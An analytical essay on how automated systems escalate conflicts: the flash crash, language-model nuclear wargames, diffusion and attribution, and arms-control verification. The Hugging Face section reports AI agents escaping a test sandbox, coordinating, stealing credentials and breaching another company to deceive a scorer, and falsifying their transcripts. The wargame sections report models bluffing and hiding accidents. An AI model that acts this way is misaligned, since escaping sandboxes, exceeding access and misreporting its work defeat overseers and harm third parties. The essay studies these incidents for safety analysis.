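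This trading mattered because the fund's program based its selling rate on trading volume. Suppose that each contract it sells changes hands five times in the next minute, counting the original sale. The program then sells another 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 contracts in response, and the effect fades. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the program sells another 1.08, so its selling speeds up even though no new investor has arrived. The real market was more complicated, but the example shows how rapid trading among other firms could make the fund's program sell faster.

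E-mini prices fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). During the fall, investors selling for reasons other than short-term trading sold about 80,000 contracts net, while comparable buyers bought only about 50,000. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

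At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard takes effect when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price more than six index points, roughly half a percent, outside the recent range. Traders can still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carries out none of them until it reopens with an auction. After this pause, prices stabilised and then began to recover.

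The pause came late because the market had fallen more than 5 percent in steps too small to trigger it. It also covered only the E-mini. Some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

The cause is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that its markets had functioned properly throughout the day and that bad news from Europe had already unsettled investors. It also said, in a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that the fund's order made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while it ran. The second figure is weak evidence that the order was harmless, because the fund had programmed its software to stay near 9 percent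 of volume, and trading among the high-frequency firms had inflated that volume.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini account and found that high-frequency traders behaved much the same during the flash crash as on the three days before. Short-term intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract order. In a version of the paper first issued in 2010, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The regulators drew partly on the team's early results, so the two accounts are not fully independent. If they are right, programs that were working normally helped produce an extreme result, as with the book.

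### From markets to a "flash war"

Analysts use the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated weapons or cyber systems start or intensify before people can intervene. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites Paul Scharre's warning about algorithms that outpace human deliberation and James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could upset nuclear deterrence.

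Several features of the market cases would probably carry over to military systems. A country could test its defence system thoroughly and still miss a fault that appears only when the system meets a particular rival's. The problem may be worse for weapons than for booksellers. Eisen could infer both pricing rules because the prices were public and the sellers applied the same rules every day, but armed forces hide their rules, and their most dangerous systems rarely meet. Traders also had years of experience with each other's programs before May 2010, whereas two navies might not learn how their autonomous ships interact until a crisis.

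Small steps can also add up without any one of them crossing a threshold that would alert someone. For this reason, the exchange's safeguard did not trigger during most of the fall in the E-mini. A commander who must approve any response above a certain size may never hear about a long series of slightly smaller ones.

Physical limits would slow some of these loops. A drone has to fly to its target, a ship can fire only the missiles it carries, and both need time to reload. Cyber defence resembles the markets more closely, because software can respond in a fraction of a second and repeat the response with little effort. But many useful attacks take weeks to prepare, so an automated system might not be able to escalate as fast as it can compute.

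Markets also have a source of negative feedback that a war may lack. When shares became very cheap, investors had a reason to buy them, which helped prices recover. An attack usually gives the victim a reason to retaliate. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades of 6 May, but a missile strike can't be reversed.

The greatest difference is that every E-mini buyer and seller traded through one exchange, which could stop them all at once without having to persuade anyone that it was sincere. Two armed forces have no such institution between them. If country A pauses its own system for five seconds, B's keeps running, and A may fear that B will use the pause. B may also not recognise the pause as restraint, since a silent system could be broken or preparing something.

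### Language models as rival leaders

A pricing rule always responds the same way to the same price, but language models respond to descriptions of a situation, and researchers have to run them against each other to learn what they do.

The first well-known studies date from 2024 and tested models that are now several generations old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations and found that most escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

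Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, published a larger simulation in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

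Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

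| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action within 50 points of the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action well above the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action well below the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average tendency | Overestimates rival by 6 | Underestimates rival by 43 | Overestimates rival by 55 |
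| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

### How well the signals matched the actions

Claude's overall figure combines different results for low-level and more severe actions. For low-level actions, it matched its signal 84 percent of the time. It went beyond its signal in 70 percent of cases when it chose an action between 200 and 500 points, which covers nuclear demonstrations and threats, and in 60 percent when it chose one above 500. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception that depended on a reputation for honesty at low stakes. Some of Claude's private explanations support this interpretation, but a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

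Another of Payne's examples is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 accurately signalled the attack it chose and an accident then escalated it. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it threatened nuclear action but chose only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it signalled and chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, at 725 points, and one of the simulation's random accidents raised the action to 1,000, which meant all-out nuclear war. Payne presents the war as a surprise that exploited GPT-5.2's mild reputation. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack because GPT-5.2's earlier signals had been inaccurate.

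It is also unclear how much a signal could mislead an opponent, because Payne's appendix describes signals in two ways that seem to conflict. According to one description, signals let players communicate within a turn. According to the other, players see an opponent's signal only on the following turn, when they also know what the opponent did. If the second description is right, a signal could affect the sender's reputation but could not give a false warning about the move it accompanied.

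### Forecasts and deadlines

The average forecast errors are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are so unevenly spaced. Near the bottom, 85 points separate a formal diplomatic protest from air strikes deep inside the opponent's territory, but near the top they amount to less than one step. The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2 usually expected too little aggression and Gemini expected too much, which Payne suggests may explain some of Gemini's own aggression. If so, the pattern resembles the arms build-up in which each side overestimates the other and responds to that overestimate.

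Forecasts failed most badly when a deadline changed how the opponent behaved. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 points, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude held a commanding lead on turn 11 and took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened major cities and won. Claude had learned its rival's past behaviour correctly, but that behaviour was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.2 would do with no turns left to recover.

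Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training rewards restraint but does not forbid escalation, so the prospect of certain defeat can override that restraint. He acknowledges that an outsider cannot prove this. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's slightly less extreme choices to all-out war.

### What the models made of accidents

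Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the affected player knew about the accident. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

The simulation prompted the affected models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever told them. Several planned to exploit the confusion. Claude suggested in a private note that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment, and Gemini hoped that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was. Their opponents generally read the accidents as deliberate. After an accident on Claude's side, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "consistent escalation bias".

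Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. But his figures suggest that the opponents may have judged reasonably. Claude went beyond its signal in 70 percent of its mid-level actions. If accidents affect 10 percent of nuclear-level moves, at most one in seven of those jumps could have been an accident, so an opponent who assumed that each jump was deliberate would have been right about six times out of seven. If a rival deliberately exceeded its signals only 2 percent of the time, the same assumption would usually be wrong, because an unexpected jump would probably be an accident.

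Frequent bluffing therefore makes real accidents harder to recognise. For example, a claim that the shot from country A's drone was an accident would have proved little.

### Different pairs, different loops

The same crisis developed very differently depending on which models played it. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a homeland military base. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going beyond a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

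As with the two booksellers, the outcome depended on which systems were paired. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have concluded that it was safe and learned little about how it behaves against Claude. Nuclear threats mostly reinforced the cycle of escalation. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

### Did the game reward escalation?

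The game largely rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was losing by almost 4 points when it threatened the other's cities. The other chose a lesser nuclear threat, and the first copy won at once, a swing of nearly 9 points in two turns. Real governments cannot expect a threat to gain them territory in this way.

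The instructions also pushed towards force. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they were warned that only the side with more territory on the last turn would get anything. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne finds this alarming, but a concession would normally have meant losing territory, and nothing else counted in the contest. Without people playing under the same rules, it is impossible to know how much of the aggression came from the models.

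The simulation also made players remember major betrayals for longer than honest behaviour. Players saw a full record of only the last five turns, but a major nuclear betrayal lost only about 15 percent of its remaining weight each turn, so about 20 percent was left after ten turns. Payne chose this rule because people remember intense events better than ordinary ones. The rule may be realistic, but it built in some of the distrust that Payne then observed.

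Twenty-one games are too few for precise conclusions. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline, but it played only four, and a player with an even chance in each would lose all four about 6 percent of the time. Deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Some of his figures are also inconsistent. The rate at which opponents backed down after nuclear use is 18 percent in the main text but 14 percent, or 4 cases out of 28, in the appendix. The Claude model was nine months old when the study appeared, and developers have since released newer models that may behave differently.

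### The same question asked five times

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, gives models separate prompts instead of having them respond to each other, which allows it to collect far more data. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the answer choices in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. The escalation questions offered five choices, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

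Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of responses for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures seem to contradict Payne, who reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his games. Part of the difference is that Payne counts every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale, including two that are threats against cities. A game also gives players many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 moves between the two players. If each move carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the instructions or the effect of facing an opponent who also escalates,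 but the two studies cannot separate these explanations.

The models' answers on the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

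Jensen and colleagues report similar sensitivity in other work. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models changed their decisions in a simulated crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Model character may be more stable in simpler games. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros examined almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them, and Claude adapted. Payne sees the same personalities in his nuclear games, although deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour so much that the resemblance holds for only half of its record. The benchmark results are another reason for caution, because models that behaved alike on escalation often differed on arms control.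 But the benchmark's questions are single multiple-choice decisions with no opponent to respond, and there are no human answers to compare with the models'.

A loop is harder to test when the systems' responses vary from run to run. Suppose that each response is equally likely to be 1.5 times as strong as the last one or 0.6 times as strong. After ten responses, the exchange will be weaker than it was at the start in about 62 percent of runs, but more than nine times as strong in about one run in 18. A tester who ran the exchange once would probably see it weaken, and could easily approve a pair of systems that sometimes escalates sharply.

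## What changes when more actors hold the capability

When two automated systems respond to each other, each side usually knows whose system it is facing. That may change once dozens of governments, companies and armed groups can run similar AI. The victim of an attack would then have more suspects, and everyone with the technology would have more rivals to watch.

### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. It is easiest to observe when a developer releases an open-weight model. The developer cannot take the model back once others have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

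A company can also copy some of a model's skill by distillation, which requires large numbers of the model's answers. The owner may notice suspicious customers in its records, but outsiders probably won't. Someone who steals the model's files gets the original instead of an imitation, and the theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has a copy.

As costs fall, more actors can acquire a capability without any contact with its first holder. If the cost of training a model to a given standard fell by two-thirds every year, a model that cost $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years. A small company or a rich criminal gang could afford that.

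The first holder's head start therefore lasts only a limited time. Most estimates put open models 4 to 10 months behind closed ones, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare before a new capability becomes widely available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the hacking ability that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 that month suggest that open models were further behind in cyberattack than in most other fields.

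An AI model alone does not make its user a skilled attacker. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war zones teach practical skills that software cannot, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and avoid countermeasures. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and reached 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but only after the attacks had multiplied. So far, human skill rather than AI has spread in this way.

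### What different holders want

A state that wants to deter its rivals needs them to know roughly what it can do. But if it demonstrates a cyber weapon in detail, they will fix the weakness the weapon exploits. It is therefore likely to make claims that its rivals can't check.

To attract customers, companies advertise what their models can do. If a company warns that a new model is dangerously good at hacking, it may be addressing regulators and investors, but a foreign government could take the warning as a threat. A criminal group usually wants money without attracting a powerful state's attention, so it benefits if the victim blames somebody else.

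A proxy is an armed group that fights with a foreign patron's support. It shares some of the patron's aims, but it may want to draw the patron deeper into its war, which the patron may be trying to avoid. If a proxy uses AI-guided drones from its patron to attack a rival's ship, the rival has to work out whether the proxy or the patron chose the target.

A capability can spread to more actors without increasing the number of attackers. Kempkey and colleagues judge that the transfer of capabilities from war zones is unlikely to increase the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism, though it will probably help more of them succeed. Most holders of a dangerous model have no wish to use it in an attack, so an analyst who counts them all as threats would overestimate the danger.

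### The arms-race equations with more actors

Richardson's model had two sides, each reacting to the other's arms. With more actors, the simplest extension is to let each one react to the sum of the others' arms:

rate of change of one actor's arms = *k* × (all the others' arms) − *a* × (its own arms) + *g*

As before, *k* is reaction, *a* is restraint and *g* is grievance. If *n* actors are all alike, each has *n* − 1 rivals, and their arms settle at

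*g* ÷ [*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*]

This works only if (*n* − 1)*k*, the combined reaction to all rivals, is smaller than *a*. The table assumes a reaction of 0.3, a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 1.

| Number of actors | Combined reaction | Resting level of each | Total arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 1.2 | None | No limit |

When a fifth actor arrives, each actor still reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.3, so none has become more hostile. But each now has four rivals, and its combined reaction to them is stronger than its restraint.

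Mistakes also matter more as the number of actors grows. Two actors would have to overestimate each other's arms more than threefold before their arms no longer settled at a resting level. Four would reach that point if they all overestimated by just over 11 percent. Even a small newcomer can have a large effect. If a fifth group holds 1 unit of arms and never builds more, each of the original four rises from 10 units to 13, because they react to one another's increases as well as to the newcomer.

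All this assumes that an actor reacts to each new rival as strongly as if that rival were the only one. The assumption fails if actors divide their attention. If each actor splits a total reaction of 0.3 among its rivals, it responds to their average level instead of their sum, and everyone settles at 1.4 whether there are two actors or fifty.

Real governments probably fall somewhere between these cases. They also don't fear every holder equally. Britain's AI, for example, gives the United States little reason to build more. The number of holders that regard each other as threats therefore matters more than the total. An intelligence agency that spreads the same staff over more rivals will also know less about each and may make larger errors.

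### Who attacked Hugging Face?

Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and whether they intended it. It becomes harder as a capability spreads, even if the evidence stays the same.

Suppose only country A and one other government could have carried out an intrusion into B's networks, and B considers them equally likely to have done it. B then finds a clue that is five times as likely if A was responsible as if someone else was. This raises the probability that A did it from 50 to 83 percent. If ten other actors could have done it, each as likely as A, the same clue raises the probability only from 9 to 33 percent. An analyst in B who still assumes there are only two suspects would be far too sure of A's guilt.

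The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was hard to attribute even though nobody involved was trying to start a conflict. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion in which an autonomous AI system, acting from start to finish, took credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face had used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, but it did not know who was responsible. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

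The attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions implied that somebody had chosen to misuse a model. An analyst can use Bayes' rule only to compare explanations they have thought of, so it can't lead them to the right one if they haven't considered it.

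The spread of AI capability helped the victim in this case. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

### How OpenAI found that it was responsible

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff connected this to a cybersecurity test but saw no link to Hugging Face.

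The link emerged on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and announced this the next day.

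Each company held part of the evidence. The server name alone might not have convinced Hugging Face, since attackers often work through other people's computers. The agents had done this, using an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. An investigator who traced the attack only that far might have blamed the customer.

OpenAI could have discovered the problem sooner. In late June, its responders had traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. If somebody had accused OpenAI on 17 July, the company would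 probably have sincerely but wrongly denied the attack.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's explanation of why the models acted as they did changed more slowly than the outside evidence. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to get solutions to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then sent three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour.

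*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that seemed impossible, but the group had already found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

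The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI later explained that its own version did not check how they had found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The researchers had unusually direct evidence of motive because they could read the agents' recorded reasoning in more than a thousand transcripts. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mainly at one week of activity, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. As with Payne's simulated leaders, the written reasoning may not be what drove the behaviour. OpenAI's August account differs in emphasis, since it still described the search for solutions as a primary driver. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that a person had ordered the attack.

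There were other such incidents in 2026. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and they entered a few more in other tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, though OpenAI had found nothing else in its own records as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

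### If the victim had been a rival's agency

If the agents had broken into a Chinese government agency because they thought it held information about the scorer, the agency's investigators would have seen stolen credentials, efforts to hide, and traces that led to an American company. They would have correctly concluded that the intruder had a purpose, but that purpose would have come from the agents, not from anyone in the company or the US government.

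The imagined break-in would count as accidental escalation if the US government were held responsible for it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, name incomplete control over a state's forces as one possible cause of such escalation. The break-in would still look deliberate, because passwords aren't usually stolen by accident. Once AI agents can plan and conceal things on their own, investigators who treat planning and concealment as signs of a government's intent would need to reconsider how much they prove.

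A government agency would also be less likely than Hugging Face to publish an account of the attack within days, or to compare credentials with an American company by phone. OpenAI might still have found the agency's credentials in its agents' files. American officials would then have had to decide whether to admit to a break-in that the Chinese might not have noticed. They could have used the US-China incident channel announced in September 2026 if it had existed by then.

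China might not have believed the admission. OpenAI could have offered the transcripts as evidence, but these would have come from the accused, and the agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Chinese officials would probably have wanted their own experts to examine the original data, and OpenAI and the US government would have had strong reasons to refuse.

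As the list of incidents grows, a real accident becomes easier to believe, but so does the excuse that country A could have offered for its drone's shot.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond to an attack by AI agents that nobody could identify at first.

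In the first turn, a cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

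The players favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

- They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- They thought an attack by terrorists might call for a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to secure networks and stop it spreading.

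The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Players in every run therefore wanted better ways to attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly and to tell accidents from deliberate attacks. They also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis began. Uncertainty about further attacks made players more inclined to act aggressively.

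In the meantime, they looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Suppose mobilising against China is worth 5 if China is responsible and −10 if it isn't. Cooperating with China is worth −6 if it is responsible and 8 if it isn't, and protecting networks is worth 3 either way. Protection is then the best choice whenever the probability that China is responsible is between about 36 and 87 percent, so a government can be fairly suspicious of its rival and still do best by protecting its networks while it waits for better evidence.

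The players also disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some thought this might be necessary, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The players were unsure whether the government could shut down selected systems, since private companies own many of them.

The exercise is better evidence of what American experts would want to know than of what a president would do. By the report's participant counts, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. None of them had to live with the consequences. The scenario also gave players a definite culprit after a week, when real investigators might still disagree about who was responsible. OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents, but it had access to both the agents' files and the victim.

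### A war that a third party starts

Catalytic escalation happens when a third party sets off a conflict between two others. Suppose an armed group wants countries A and B to fight. It uses AI agents to attack B's military network through computers in A and leaves clues that point to A's government. If B retaliates against A, the group has started a war between two much stronger powers while using few of its own resources.

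As the capability spreads, more groups could try this. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 5 percent with five groups and 39 percent with fifty. The chance of war is much lower, because B would also have to blame A and decide to retaliate.

A third party may also draw great powers into a conflict without deceiving anyone. Kempkey and colleagues analyse this risk by multiplying four factors: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers back opposing sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often diplomacy fails to calm the situation. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year (researchers counted 61 in 2024), great powers take opposing sides in 10 percent of them, 5 percent of those escalate, and diplomacy calms 99 percent of the escalating ones. The risk of a great-power war is then 0.3 percent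 a year. If diplomacy succeeds only 95 percent of the time, the risk rises fivefold to 1.5 percent.

None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this reflects good management, not low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, channels for talking to each other, and some distance from what their proxies did. The superpowers also recognised each other's nuclear red lines.

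Some of their evidence is indirect. They cite the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American warning systems produced from 1977 to 1984, which show that nuclear forces were dangerous but not that proxy wars made them more so. The record of proxy wars is also too short to settle the argument. If there had been 40, each with an independent 5 percent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still have been about a 13 percent chance that all of them stayed limited.

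AI could weaken the conditions that helped contain proxy conflicts. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship for a local target, and faster attacks would leave leaders less time to find out what had happened. But AI could also improve warning and communication. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that proxy conflict combined with AI is "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of great-power war, but that the increase may be small. Their argument depends on capable AI reaching the groups and smaller states involved, and they do not predict when that will happen.

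### When deniability holds a conflict back

Uncertain attribution sometimes helps prevent escalation. A state that acts through a proxy can pursue a limited aim without openly challenging its rival, and the rival can avoid a public confrontation by accepting the pretence. Kempkey and colleagues cite the Donbas region of Ukraine, where Russia fought through proxies from 2014. They argue that the larger confrontation with NATO came when Russia abandoned this approach and invaded openly in 2022. But the invasion was also far larger than the earlier fighting, so the loss of deniability cannot fully explain the larger confrontation.

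The Korean War offers a clearer example, because American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were secretly flying combat missions against American aircraft. The political scientist Austin Carson has shown that these leaders kept what they knew quiet, partly because they feared that public anger would push them towards a wider war.

AI could make proxy attacks cheaper and easier to deny, which might tempt great powers to join more conflicts while keeping each one limited. But deniability restrained both sides in the Korean War because Soviet leaders limited what their pilots could do, and American leaders could see this. AI agents that break out of a test have no such limits, and the victim can't infer from their behaviour how far any government wants to go.

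The players in RAND's exercise wanted fast attribution, and the Korean case suggests that a government may also want to keep the answer private, which is not always possible. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly traced a long series of cyberattacks to a unit of the Chinese army. A company has good reason to publish such findings, because other potential victims need the warning, but publication makes it harder for its government to pretend not to know who was responsible.

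## What can interrupt the loop

During the Korean War, American leaders kept the conflict limited by staying quiet about what they knew. Most proposals for AI competition instead try to give rivals better information, or more time to use the information they have. Which proposals would help depends on where the loop goes wrong.

| Step | Measures | Error they can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Disclosure, verification | A wrong estimate of what the rival has |
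| Interpreting | Costly signals, shared definitions | A wrong belief about what the rival wants |
| Responding | Delay, human authorisation | A response that is too fast or too strong |
| The next round | Hotlines, incident notification | A reply to an act that the rival did not intend or could explain |

If country B's analysts have counted the chips in the valley correctly but misjudged their purpose, they need evidence about country A's intentions rather than a more accurate count.

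Correcting one side's error can be enough to stop a build-up. In the earlier example, each side overestimated the other's additions twofold, so it answered 100 new units of computing power with 120 instead of 60, and the loop gain was 1.44. Suppose A now lets B check its real additions, while B discloses nothing. B then answers 100 units with 60, while A still answers 100 with 120. The loop gain falls to 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and the build-up dies away even though A still overestimates B. A government may therefore gain from being open even when its rival stays secretive.

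### Verification and what it exposes

Governments seldom agree to be this open. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but the same information may help a rival attack it. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

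United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons during the 1990s. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed sites including those of Saddam Hussein's security services. A few weeks later, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. A ruler who expects inspections to be used for spying has a reason to obstruct them even if he has no forbidden weapons left. American and British leaders took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

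The data centre in the valley poses the same problem. Suppose an agreement to keep military training out of it would be worth 4 units to A, and B will sign only if inspectors would catch at least 80 percent of violations.

| What inspectors see | Violations they catch | Cost to A of what they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, from outside | 30% | 0 |
| Records of the jobs each chip ran | 60% | 2 |
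| Computer code and training data | 90% | 7 |

Both A and B want an agreement, but A would accept only the first or second arrangement and B only the third, so they sign nothing. If tamper-resistant hardware made the chip records reliable enough to catch 85 percent of violations, both would accept the second arrangement. Brundage hopes for this kind of technology.

Inspectors who visit an AI site also learn where its power and cooling equipment is, which matters to A if it fears a preventive attack. A state with spare sites and power supplies risks less by showing what it has, so resilience may make verification easier unless the state achieves that resilience by hiding its computers.

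### A cartel to mark military AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" rather than a way to verify limits on AI in general. Leading states and companies would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable. AI systems for weapons might carry verifiable watermarks, run on separate hardware, or have particular safety protocols. Civilian systems would lack these features, so an observer could tell the two apart.

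Companies would need a reason to accept the extra work. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might pay more for compliant systems, keep other suppliers out of lucrative markets, and help cover the cost of compliance. They point out that companies have joined restrictive groups for such reasons before.

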